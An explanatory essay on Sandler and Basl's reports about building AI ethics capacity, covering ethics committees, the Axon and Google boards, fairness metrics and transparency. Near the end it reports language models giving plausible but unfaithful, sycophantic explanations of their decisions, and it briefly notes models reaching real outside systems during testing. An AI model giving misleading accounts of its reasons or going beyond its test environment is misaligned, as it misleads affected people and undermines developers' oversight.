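# Ronald Sandler and the Northeastern Ethics Institute on Building AI Ethics Capacity in Organizations

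## What does Ronald Sandler mean by ethics capacity, and why would an organization need it?

Ronald Sandler is a moral philosopher who directs the Ethics Institute, a research and teaching centre at Northeastern University in Boston. He works mainly on environmental ethics and the ethics of emerging technologies, and Northeastern University's *Ronald Sandler* lists books on both. Most of his work on how organizations should handle artificial intelligence is co-written with John Basl, a philosopher in the same department who specializes in AI ethics and is an associate director of the Institute, according to Northeastern University's *John Basl*.

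Many companies and public bodies had published AI principles that promised fairness, privacy or transparency, but they had little idea how to apply them to a particular product. Sandler and Basl wrote reports about this problem in 2019 and 2021. They argue that an organization needs ethics capacity, meaning the people, structures, procedures and knowledge that let it notice an ethical issue, analyse it and act on it.

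### Where the two reports came from

The first report is Sandler and Basl (2019), *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*. It grew out of a project that Basl and Sandler's *Data Ethics* describes as a collaboration between the Institute and Accenture, a global consulting firm. Sandler recalled in Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map* that the need for committees to oversee data ethics had become clear about a year earlier. Nobody had good guidance on how to build one, so he and Basl borrowed from fields that already had such committees, chiefly medical research. Accenture and the Institute released the report together at the end of August 2019, as The Wall Street Journal's *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019) announced.

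Accenture holds the copyright. The back page names Sandler and Basl as authors and gives Steven Tiell, who ran the firm's work on responsible innovation, as the Accenture contact. (Some press coverage blurred this: Forbes' *‘The Algorithm Made Me Do It’* (2020) made Tiell a third author.)

The GeoTech Center at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published the second report, *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (Basl, Sandler and Tiell, 2021), in August 2021. The title page lists all three names, but the contributors page credits Basl and Sandler as authors and Tiell as contributing editor. Tiell was then an Accenture employee and a fellow of the GeoTech Center.

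Accenture sells advice on this subject, so it stood to gain if readers concluded that they needed ethics capacity. According to the Atlantic Council, Tiell founded the firm's practice in responsible innovation and data ethics. *Steven Tiell*, a speaker's biography from IEEE, calls that practice "fast-growing". Neither report names anyone who paid for it. The Atlantic Council states in the 2021 report that its donors do not determine the conclusions. When it launched the GeoTech Center, it listed Accenture among the founding partners supporting the center.

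### What the term covers

Neither report formally defines ethics capacity, so its meaning has to be inferred from how they use the term. In 2019 Sandler and Basl write of the capacity "to anticipate and address ethical issues" in the use of data, and also to spot uses of data that would serve the organization's mission. In 2021 they write that an organization that has adopted principles still has the hard work of determining what each one requires in a given context and building the capacity to carry that out. Without both, they warn, the principles amount to "ethics washing", a show of commitment that changes nothing in practice. In Northeastern University's *Why do companies struggle with ethical artificial intelligence?*, Basl explained that the first report is about building the capacity and the second describes part of the work that capacity is needed for.

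Capacity in this sense is different from commitment. A bank may sincerely promise to explain its lending decisions and still employ nobody to decide whether a rejected applicant should get a list of factors, a written account or a conversation. A company might also have capacity without commitment, if it assembles excellent people and procedures and then overrules them.

Sandler and Basl list eight ways to build capacity in the 2019 report:

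- appointing a chief data or AI officer whose responsibilities include ethics
- setting up a high-level advisory group
- making privacy and ethics risk assessments part of decision-making
- training employees and giving them guidelines
- creating tools or incentives that encourage employees to flag questionable practices
- certifying data sources or auditing AI systems against clear standards
- placing people on project teams to represent legal, ethical and social perspectives
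- creating ethics committees that advise on concrete decisions as well as on policy

They call the eight measures complementary, for example because the same people can serve in several. A chief ethics officer might chair the committee, and some committee members might sit on the advisory group or teach the training. A stronger reason, which they don't state, is that each measure has weaknesses that another can make up for. Training may help an engineer recognize that a data set is sensitive, but it doesn't give them the power to stop the project. Encouraging staff to report concerns achieves little unless somebody competent receives the reports. An ethicist on the design team might catch a fault early, but they work to the same launch date as everyone else and may miss it, in which case an audit can find it once the system is running.

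The 2021 list is longer and includes work outside the organization. Basl and colleagues add talking with the communities a system affects, hiring social scientists, joining industry groups that share experience, and funding basic research in AI ethics.

Both lists collect measures that organizations were already trying. The footnotes in the 2019 report mostly cite examples and proposals, not evidence that a measure worked. One footnote on advisory groups cites a news story about the council that Google announced in March 2019 and scrapped about a week later, months before the report came out.

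### The argument from the limits of law

Why would a company that obeys the law need any of this? The case in the 2019 report runs roughly as follows.

1. Obeying the law is the least that an organization owes people. It is not enough to keep their trust, manage risk or live up to the organization's own values.
2. Law lags behind technology, so organizations face ethical questions before any adequate legal rule exists.
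3. The public and employees expect more than legal compliance.
4. An organization that disappoints them loses trust and takes on new risks and liabilities.
5. Data and AI affect people's lives and reshape society, whatever the law happens to require.

So an organization needs its own way to decide questions the law doesn't address. On this view, rules written in advance won't suffice because data ethics has no settled set of answers for a compliance department to enforce.

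The support for these premises is uneven. Sandler and Basl say it is "now clear" that neither the public nor employees are satisfied with mere compliance, but they cite no source. For the claims that capacity protects trust and reduces risk, they cite papers that Accenture published, one of them by Tiell. Much of the business case depends on these empirical claims, which may well be true, but the evidence cited for them comes from a firm with a commercial interest in the matter.

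Premises 3 and 4 have a deeper problem. They appeal to the organization's own interest, which gives it a reason to act ethically only if somebody is likely to find out when it doesn't. For example, a lender's pricing model might profitably charge more to people from certain neighbourhoods, in a place where no law forbids it. Each borrower sees only one offer, and nobody outside the firm has the data to compare offers, so the lender loses no trust. If its managers care only about liability, they may even prefer that nobody inside the firm investigates, since a court could later demand the findings.

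Only premise 5 covers this lender. It gives a moral reason, which holds whether or not anybody is watching. But it is incomplete, because many things affect people's lives without wronging them. It needs the further premise that people have a claim to fair treatment from those whose decisions shape their lives. Basl and colleagues came close to stating this in 2021, when they grounded justice in the equal worth and political standing of people. Sandler himself expressed a similar aim when he told a meeting of business, government and university leaders that AI should "improve human flourishing in socially just and sustainable ways", according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern’s Seattle Campus convenes leaders in business, government, and academia*.

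The 2019 report, though, devotes most of a page to trust, liability and expectations before stating the moral premise in one sentence. That emphasis makes sense in a document written to persuade managers, but it leaves the argument weakest where misconduct is most profitable.

A moral reason alone doesn't move people who are indifferent to it, but Basl seems to have a different audience in mind. He told Northeastern University that most companies mean well but lack resources and cannot tell which of their fairness metrics would serve their aims. The 2021 report gives them a process to follow "if they want to sincerely realize their values". The argument is a good one for such companies, since they lack the ability to act. An unscrupulous lender already knows enough, and pressure to change would have to come from outside the firm.

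### Avoiding oversight, or expecting it?

This is awkward for the 2019 report, in which Sandler and Basl promote ethics capacity partly because it can help organizations shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight". Two years later Basl told the university's news service that "Regulation is going to have to come", and in the same story he and Sandler suggested that a federal body such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau might step in. A photo caption in the story credits their research with recommending federal regulation, but the 2021 report contains no such recommendation. It notes only that organizations lack robust guidance from regulators.

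The two statements are compatible because one describes an advantage to a firm that acts early, and the other is a forecast about government. A company could build capacity in 2019, influence the rules as they were developed, and find them easier to follow once they took effect.

As advice to a legislator, however, they conflict. If voluntary ethics capacity persuades lawmakers to regulate lightly, the firms that built none also benefit, though strict oversight is the best remedy for them. The 2019 sentence gives companies a reason to invest in ethics, but governments should not treat it as a reason to regulate less.

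### How the argument stands after the EU AI Act

Premise 2 was easy to accept in 2019, when Sandler and Basl wrote that organizations had "very little guidance" beyond legal compliance. In 2021 they predicted that expectations would continue to exceed the law because technology moves faster than regulation. The most obvious test of that prediction is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. For Europe in late 2026, the 2019 description is out of date. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and transparency rules since August 2026.

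But the provisions closest to the two reports' examples have not taken effect. Sandler and Basl write about loans, hiring and criminal justice. The EU AI Act treats many uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk, as the National Law Review explains. The duties for these systems include risk management, transparency and data governance, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

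The lawmakers' explanation seems to confirm premise 2. They had written the duties before the means of meeting them were ready. In the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they blame late technical standards, which show providers how to comply, and delays in setting up national authorities.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave companies more time, with changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, a company that builds no ethics capacity before December 2027 will face much the same duties with less time to prepare.

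The amendment also weakened the legal duty on staff training, one of the items on the 2019 list. The original act required organizations that provide or deploy AI to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding. The lawmakers cite the burden on smaller firms, and add that AI literacy should be "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". Sandler and Basl would presumably agree that it should be a priority, but here that claim helps to justify a weaker duty. Presenting voluntary capacity as an alternative to oversight carries this risk.

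Even where the law does apply, it often leaves the hard judgement to the company. Since 2 December 2026 the act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break this rule without intending such use if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces these images and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. EU lawmakers say the safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, match the state of the art, and either prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Someone at the company has to decide what counts as sufficient for its own model and be able to defend that decision.

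Detailed regulation has therefore not removed the need for ethics capacity, and in cases like this one it adds to it. Sandler and Basl argued in 2019 mainly from gaps in the law, but a European company in 2026 also needs capable people to comply with the law. Compliance is a firmer business reason than reputation because violations carry penalties. But a company could comply with staff who ask only what a regulator would accept, and they would have no advice for the lender whose profitable practice no rule forbids.

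## How should an organization build an AI ethics committee, and does one change decisions?

The ethics committee is the only one of the eight measures on Sandler and Basl's 2019 list that they work out in detail. It is a standing group with mixed expertise that either advises on an organization's projects or policies or has to approve them. In *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, they argue that such a group suits a field with few settled answers because its members can reason through new cases together and build up precedents.

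Sandler and his colleagues acknowledge that no data or AI ethics committee had an established record of working well in 2019. "We don't think we've got it all figured out," Sandler told Northeastern University. They offer questions for an organization to answer rather than recommending a single form of committee, and they draw those questions largely from committees in other fields.

### Four older kinds of committee

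An institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects in the United States before it begins. US regulators introduced this rule after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis studies, in which researchers deceived vulnerable people and exposed them to needless harm. The law is based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice, but no statute could list what those values require of every experiment, so the law leaves that judgement to the board. Federal guidance on membership is meant to ensure that the board is competent to make it.

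Committees on animal research have similar powers over most work with vertebrates. They apply a fairly definite test: an experiment must be likely to produce useful knowledge, and the researchers must harm the animals as little as they can. These committees often have a member from outside the institution, who has less reason to protect its goals.

Hospital ethics committees mostly advise. They comment on policy, guide clinicians and offer consultations to patients, so a committee can evidently have a role without the power to veto decisions.

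The nearest precedent for a company's AI ethics committee is the committee that oversees research on human embryonic stem cells. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for this research but issued no rules on its distinctive ethical problems. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, convened experts and other interested parties to write guidelines, and research institutions set up oversight committees in response. Federal law didn't require these committees, but the institutions didn't have to invent their own standards because a respected outside body had supplied them. A company that wanted an AI ethics committee in 2019 had no such guidelines to adopt.

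Sandler and Basl write that all four kinds of committee have worked well. They cite regulations, guidelines and a history of misconduct, but no study of whether the committees improved decisions.

### What the organization has to decide

The questions in the 2019 report fall into five groups: the committee's function, its ethical content (the values and rules it applies), its composition, its position and powers, and its procedures. Function comes first because the other answers depend on it. A committee that writes policy for a whole company needs different members and powers from one that rules on particular products.

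A hypothetical chain of shops wants cameras at its doors that compare every face with a list of people it has caught stealing. Sandler and Basl propose five kinds of committee member, and each might ask a different question about this plan.

| Member | Contribution to the committee | Possible question about the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expert | Explains the system to the other members | How often does it mistake an innocent shopper for someone on the list? |
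| Ethics expert | Clarifies values and brings comparable cases from other fields | Do shoppers consent if their only alternative is to go elsewhere? |
| Legal expert | Checks compliance and points out gaps in the law | Which rules on biometric data apply in each place where the chain trades? |
| Subject-matter expert | Knows the setting and how people work in it | What will a guard do in the first minute after an alert? |
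| Citizen participant | Raises the concerns of the public | What happens to a teenager on the list who has no other grocer nearby? |

One person can fill two of these roles, and a small firm can bring in outside experts. Sandler and Basl suggest a citizen participant only "in some cases". This looks like one of those cases, because nobody else on the committee is likely to represent the people on camera.

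Most of the other members would probably work for the retailer, so they would have a conflict of interest even if they meant well. Sandler and Basl describe several safeguards in their 2019 report. At least one member can come from outside the organization, as on animal research committees. A policy can forbid retaliation against members for their decisions. One member can announce every decision while votes and comments stay anonymous. Clear rules on appointment, terms and removal make it harder to pack the committee. Publishing the committee's findings might earn trust, but members also need enough confidentiality to speak freely, and Sandler and Basl leave each organization to find the balance.

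The committee's authority can vary widely. A weak committee is optional to consult, and teams may ignore its advice. A stronger one might require a team to watch for problems after release. The strongest committees must be consulted and can delay a launch until the team has dealt with the issues. Sandler and Basl think this much power may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, since elsewhere it could be burdensome and inefficient.

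### The retailer's cameras under review

In the review process that Sandler and Basl sketch, the project team first assesses its own plan, chooses a type of review and writes a protocol, a document that describes the project in detail. For the cameras, the protocol would cover what data the retailer collects, how it stores them and who can see them. It should also explain what stops the marketing department from using the same data later to track regular customers.

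If the team thinks the plan raises no significant issue, it applies for expedited review. One committee member or a small subgroup then agrees or refers the plan to the full committee. A team that expects significant issues applies directly to the full committee, which may ask for clarification before it decides.

The team's own assessment is the weak point, because a manager with a launch date to meet has an incentive to describe the cameras as a routine security upgrade, and a single reviewer may know only what is in the protocol. The retailer can guard against this with a fixed rule. Sandler and Basl name facial recognition among the uses so sensitive that an organization might require at least a consultation or pre-review every time. For a system that scans every customer, mandatory full review seems better.

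The full committee then needs standards to judge by. The 2019 report has five, as illustrations:

- Does the project advance the organization's aims and values enough to justify its risks and costs, including those to society?
- Is it likely to break a law or one of the organization's fundamental commitments?
- Would an impartial citizen agree that the organization had considered the ethics with due diligence?
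- Could the organization get the same benefits in a way that fits its values better, without much extra cost?
- Could damage to its reputation seriously hurt the brand?

The question about alternatives is probably the most useful, because to answer it, the retailer would have to compare the cameras with extra staff or locked cabinets. Due diligence is a weaker standard than it seems, since a company can study a plan carefully and still do wrong. Cameras that shoppers never notice would pass the reputation test.

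Suppose the committee finds that the system flags some innocent shoppers and that the chain gives them no way to challenge a match. A purely advisory committee would describe these problems in what Sandler and Basl call an Ethical Issues Profile. The project team would read it but would still be free to install the cameras right away.

If the committee can withhold approval, it can act on the same findings. It could approve the cameras on condition that a trained employee checks each match and that shoppers can appeal, or send the plan back for changes and a second review. The team also has a reason to consult early, because a late objection would make it miss the launch date. But the retailer has to set a quorum and decide what majority is needed and whether any single member has a veto. If most members report to executives who want the cameras, the committee may never withhold approval.

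Sandler and Basl recommend regular audits of the committee. Outsiders could observe its meetings, experts could evaluate its decisions, or an auditor could submit test cases. For example, the auditor might submit a fictional plan with a clause that lets a retailer sell face data, and see whether anybody notices. That would test the members' judgement, but to find out whether the company follows their advice, the auditor would have to compare past advice with what the teams then did.

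### Does the comparison with medicine hold?

The mix of members and the procedures used in medical research carry over well, but the legal authority doesn't. If an IRB withholds approval, the researcher cannot lawfully begin the study. The retailer's committee has only the power its employer grants, and the employer can withdraw that power just when a refusal would cost the company most.

Universities, like companies, have a conflict of interest, because they gain grants and reputation from the research their IRBs review. Unlike a company, though, a university faces legal limits on what it can do about an unwelcome decision.

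Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, address this problem for companies that build the most advanced AI. They call the 2019 report the most important earlier work for their purposes, but say its discussion "lacks both breadth and depth". The complaint is fair about funding, at least, because Sandler and Basl want the committee to have adequate resources but none of their questions covers who should pay for it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can use direct funding as leverage over a board, and that management can disband an internal board at will.

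The strongest alternative Schuett and colleagues describe is a separate legal entity whose decisions bind the company by contract. They knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for it through a trust, several years in advance. A company could still break such a contract, and the worst legal consequence would be liability for the breach. They also expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment.

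### Google's council and Axon's board

Google's short-lived 2019 advisory council had eight outside experts. They were to meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, according to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Time reported that within a week of the announcement, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another.

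Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher on Google's council, wrote that its members knew things Google didn't and were likely to be forceful and critical, and she thought them willing to change their minds (Bryson 2019). But the council collapsed over its membership before anyone could learn whether its advice would have changed a product. Its collapse shows that a company can lose a committee by choosing the members badly. Choosing members is one of the decisions that Sandler and Basl tell organizations to make by clear rules.

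Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted long enough for its work to be judged. Sandler and Basl cited it in 2019 as an example of an ethics committee. Axon paid the board's members, who were outside experts and met formally twice a year. Staff from the Policing Project at New York University supported their work.

For a time the board had influence. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), its members credit the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media. They had joined knowing they could only advise, and Axon had rejected their advice before.

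In 2021 Axon told the board about a plan for drones armed with Tasers, according to the Policing Project (2023). The board deliberated for more than a year. In May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to constant camera surveillance.

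The board had never considered this use. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged the chief executive not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Nine members resigned on 6 June. Fortune (2022) reported that the board had 12 members, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported 13.

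Axon paused the drone project within days. The board probably did affect this decision, but it did so through resignations, which members can't repeat to influence later decisions. A formal veto might not have prevented the resignations. Axon had already broken a promise to consult the board, and it could have bypassed a veto just as easily if the veto rested on the company's word.

The board's best-known success did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon's chief executive called the trial early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. The board had found facial recognition too unreliable for police cameras, so better accuracy would answer part of its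 objection. Friedman wants Axon to publish the evidence, and objects that the company went ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Google and Axon both relied on outsiders. To learn how people fared inside companies, Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events in 2022 for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Twenty-one of the interviewees worked, or had worked, on responsible AI, the usual business name for developing AI in line with ethical values. The other four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees' employers ranged from about 6,000 staff to hundreds of thousands.

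Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but three things hindered the staff's work. Launch dates took priority, so a team might agree with a criticism and still have no time to act on it. Managers sometimes refused outright to delay a launch for an ethics fix, as the lead author explained in Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). Companies rewarded measurable results such as revenue or numbers of users, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

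Without formal authority, the staff had to persuade one team at a time. Some felt they risked their careers when they objected, and Ali and colleagues found the risk especially damaging for people from marginalized backgrounds. These workers lacked the power and resources that Sandler and Basl had called for, and often the protection from retaliation too.

A few interviewees described a process much like the one in the 2019 report. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and committee approval for sensitive uses. These interviewees generally liked the process, and others said that early consultation had worked better than late. Their accounts support compulsory early review, but they are the opinions of people who did the work. Ali and colleagues did not measure whether products improved. The sample is also small and may not be typical. The researchers contacted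 more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews cover large technology companies in the early 2020s, and practice may have changed since.

Sandler and Basl ask when an organization should consult its committee. The same question applies to testing AI models, though they did not discuss such cases. In 2026 some models entered real outside systems while their developers were still testing them. A committee review just before launch would have come too late, so developers of such models have reason to require review before risky tests begin.

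### Telling a serious ethics office from a symbolic one

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious*, use a theory of power from research on organizations to explain how outsiders can tell whether a company's ethics body matters. On this theory, an ethics office has power if it helps the organization cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is so central that work would soon suffer without it. They consider an office without power merely symbolic, however thoughtful its members. Their main example is Google's council, whose unpaid members would have met four times a year to give advice that product teams could ignore.

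They also ask where such power could come from. An office becomes hard to do without when customers or the public keep up the pressure, when regulators demand ethical standards, or when people the company needs, such as investors or key engineers, threaten to leave. This fills a gap in the 2019 report, in which Sandler and Basl ask how much authority an organization should give its committee, but not what would make the organization respect that authority once doing so became expensive.

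Biddle and colleagues use their account to draw up questions that journalists, auditors and regulators can ask about a company's ethics office. They can ask whether some projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused one, and whether other departments follow its rules. Asking about budget, staff and dismissal can reveal that an office has real power but is too small for its task, or that the company overrides it whenever a deadline is close. Biddle and colleagues think that if a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer, outsiders have good reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof of it.

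Axon's board is a difficult case for this theory. It only gave advice, it met formally twice a year, and the company carried on after most of its members left. It looks symbolic by the test of centrality, yet it helped keep facial recognition off police cameras for six years. Biddle and colleagues could reply that power comes in degrees, and that the board must have had some because Axon paused a project when members quit. But then nobody could have inferred that power from the board's formal position before the crisis. A record of which projects an ethics body stopped or changed, and whether the company later revived them, would be better evidence.

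## How does a promise of fairness or transparency become something an organization can check?

Even a powerful ethics committee needs something definite to enforce. If a bank promises that its AI will be fair, neither the committee nor the customers can tell whether it has kept the promise until somebody works out what fairness requires of its loan model. Basl and colleagues address this problem in the 2021 report, where they point out that adopting a statement of principles is easy. Ethics washing is still a concern, and *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes scholars' warnings that companies can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability.

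The method starts from a foundational value, something basic that matters ethically. The organization identifies a core principle that protects the value, works out what the principle commits it to in a particular context, and sets a standard for judging whether it has kept that commitment. Basl and colleagues call the principle and its context-specific commitments together "normative content", meaning guidance on what people ought to do that is specific enough to act on.

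### Informed consent as the model

Their model is medicine, where the foundational value is respect for persons. People have rights over themselves, so doctors and researchers must not manipulate or deceive them, or be overly paternalistic. Medicine protects this autonomy mainly by requiring informed consent.

That principle alone is too general for a researcher to act on, so bioethicists divide it into three conditions. Disclosure means giving people clear, accurate and relevant information. Comprehension means presenting it in a form they can understand. Voluntariness means that they decide without coercion or undue influence. Each condition leads to concrete practices, such as giving the information in a patient's own language and stating the risks plainly, which a reviewer can check by reading the consent form.

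The practices that apply a principle in medicine have to differ between an emergency room and a routine clinic, and the field is still refining them after decades. Basl and colleagues conclude that an organization can't turn a principle into practices once and treat the work as finished.

The example also has a limit they don't discuss. A signature is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the patient understood. An organization can meet a measurable standard without protecting the value behind it. Informed consent also mostly serves one value, autonomy, while a promise of justice covers several principles that can conflict.

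### What a lender and a welfare agency owe

Basl and colleagues distinguish three forms of justice. Procedural justice concerns how a process works, distributive justice concerns who gets the benefits and burdens, and recognition justice concerns how a system represents people. For instance, a hate speech filter that wrongly flags the way many African Americans write fails to meet the standard of recognition justice, even if every post goes through the same procedure.

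More specific principles suit particular settings. In schooling, equality of opportunity often matters most; in some social services, priority for the worst off; and in innovation, rewarding people according to what they deserve. Basl and colleagues therefore ask which principle fits a context, not which account of justice is correct. People with different theories of justice can then agree about a case, although deciding which principle fits is itself a moral judgement.

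They illustrate the point with two invented organizations.

| | Private lender | Public social service agency |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational value | Equal worth and political standing | Equal worth and political standing |
| Principles | Nondiscrimination, equal treatment, equal access | Nondiscrimination, ensured access, benefit to the worst off |
| Commitments | Encourage applications from diverse communities, explain refusals, take part in regular audits | Presume that people are eligible, explain refusals and hear appeals, help people apply, find those who may qualify |

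The agency owes applicants more than the lender does because its mission is to provide benefits to certain groups. A lender may reasonably decline an applicant whose records are incomplete, but an agency that presumes eligibility has to help find the missing records. The lender can also have further duties, since a history of discrimination may call for reparation and a declared social mission may require it to benefit the worst off.

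These examples lack the last step, the standard of evaluation. Without one, a lender could meet a commitment to "encourage applications from diverse communities" with a single leaflet. Basl and colleagues want commitments that an organization can measure, but they let each organization choose the measure.

### Equal accuracy with unequal mistakes

That choice can determine whether a system looks fair, as it did with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Citing a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, Basl and colleagues write that the tool was about equally accurate for Black and white people but made different kinds of mistakes about each group. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

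| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People who do not | 600 | 600 |
| Correct predictions | 700 | 700 |
| False alarms | 240 | 60 |
| Misses | 60 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% |

The tool's predictions are correct for 70% of the people in each group. But among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be labeled high-risk. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

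Reoffending is equally common in these two groups, so equal error rates are mathematically possible. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot achieve every kind of parity at once. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another, and the tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both. A high-risk label is then correct for 320 of 440 people in the first group (73%) but for only 160 of 320 in the second (50%).

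After choosing a metric, an organization still has to decide whether to express the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that this choice can affect the result. For example, false positive rates of 4% and 1% are only three percentage points apart, but one is four times the other, and a company can report whichever figure sounds better.

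Basl and colleagues judge that COMPAS treated people equally in terms of accuracy but overpredicted reoffending by Black people, a failure that mattered more for justice. They think training data from overpoliced communities plausibly explains the overprediction. They also fault the tool for leaving out other considerations, such as restitution.

They put overprediction first, probably because wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend can take away that person's freedom, but they don't argue for this choice. Failing to predict a reoffence also harms people, so a full defence would have to weigh the two harms. If overpolicing distorts the records, it also affects the check, because an auditor would probably use arrests or convictions to count who reoffended.

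### When the just choice is to do without AI

Basl and colleagues give two reasons why a developer can't fully avoid these disputes by building justice into the algorithm. First, justice has no general formula, and its principles have no fixed ranking, so someone who knows the context has to judge what matters there. Second, an algorithm may be unable to apply the right considerations even after people have identified them. The data may not exist, or it may be wrong to collect them. Some considerations can't be expressed mathematically, and others require that a person be responsible for the decision.

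They expect many just systems to combine software with human judgement, for example by supporting a social worker without replacing them. Justice may sometimes require an organization not to use AI at all. Their example is trial by jury, which justice might require even if an algorithm could better tell the guilty from the innocent.

The example is persuasive about who should have the authority to convict. But the more accurate algorithm would presumably send fewer innocent people to prison, and Basl and colleagues offer no test for when a fair procedure justifies the additional wrongful convictions. Their conclusion is still useful to a review committee because it makes deciding not to build a system a legitimate option.

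### Four kinds of transparency

An organization that promises transparency also has to work out why it matters in the case at hand, and to whom. Basl and colleagues describe four forms:

- Interpretability: experts can determine how the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Explainability: the organization can give people an explanation that they can understand as justifying a particular decision.
- Justified opacity: the system remains opaque, but the organization openly gives good reasons for using it, such as much greater accuracy.
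- Auditability: somebody can examine a set of decisions, periodically or after noticing a pattern, to see whether the system respects the relevant values.

A system can be interpretable without being explainable. An expert can easily read a credit formula that deducts 50 points for living in certain postcodes, but the lender may be unable to justify the deduction.

The kind of transparency an organization needs depends on why it wants it. Researchers who use an algorithm to find promising drugs need it to be interpretable so that they can learn from it, perhaps including why a treatment works. For a diagnostic tool whose occasional failures do patients little harm, the main concerns are health, reliability and trust. In that case, Basl and colleagues accept an opaque system if its accuracy justifies using it and regular audits confirm that it stays accurate.

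Lending is more demanding. An applicant needs an explanation to see whether the lender treated them fairly and what they could change before applying again. A rejected applicant couldn't learn this from an audit showing that most decisions were sound. The lender needs interpretability to make sure that the model complies with the law, for instance that it doesn't use race or a proxy for it.

This is the most practical part of the 2021 report, because each form of transparency follows from a stated purpose. Justified opacity is the easiest form to abuse, since a developer who wants to avoid giving explanations has an incentive to call a tool low-risk. Someone other than the developer should make that judgement.

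### Can a language model explain its own decision?

Large language models can write fluent reasons for their decisions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these explanations are often highly plausible but questionably faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model has no access to the internal process that produced its output, and asking it for an explanation may change its decision. Models can also produce coherent but misleading reasons, partly because they tend to agree with users. Studies the paper cites found that these explanations often persuade people even when the model's answer is wrong.

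Suppose a model refuses a loan application because the applicant's address resembles those of past defaulters, but its generated explanation cites low income. The applicant might work longer hours, apply again, and get another refusal.

The explanation in this case arguably meets the 2021 definition of explainability, since low income could justify a refusal. But Basl and colleagues evidently want more, because they also write that people often need to know the reasons that "led to the decisions about them". A lender that follows their method should therefore also require explanations to be faithful to the actual reasons for a decision.

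Checking whether an explanation is faithful is hard. A common test is to remove the parts of the input that the explanation mentions and see whether the decision changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for language models. The same prompt can produce a different answer each time it is run, a missing comma can change the result, and a model may answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant words are gone.

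A lender could instead use a simpler, interpretable model. Or it could follow a suggestion from Herrewijnen and colleagues and treat the language model's text as an argument for a human decision-maker to assess. If neither is possible, the 2021 method implies that the lender shouldn't use the system for this purpose.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023) argues that explanations that satisfy our moral reasons for wanting them are "difficult, if not impossible" to get from automated systems. That would affect European law too, since Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* counts a right to an explanation among the requirements of procedural fairness. In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) ask what organizations owe, besides explanations, to people evaluated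 by opaque systems.

### Choosing the convenient principle

Since the 2021 report has no rule for ranking conflicting principles, an organization could choose the reading that suits it. A lender accused of approving too few applicants from a poor district could appeal to equal treatment, and if its model was then found to make more mistakes there, it could appeal to equal access. "Companies define principles based on what they’re already doing," one adviser said in *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

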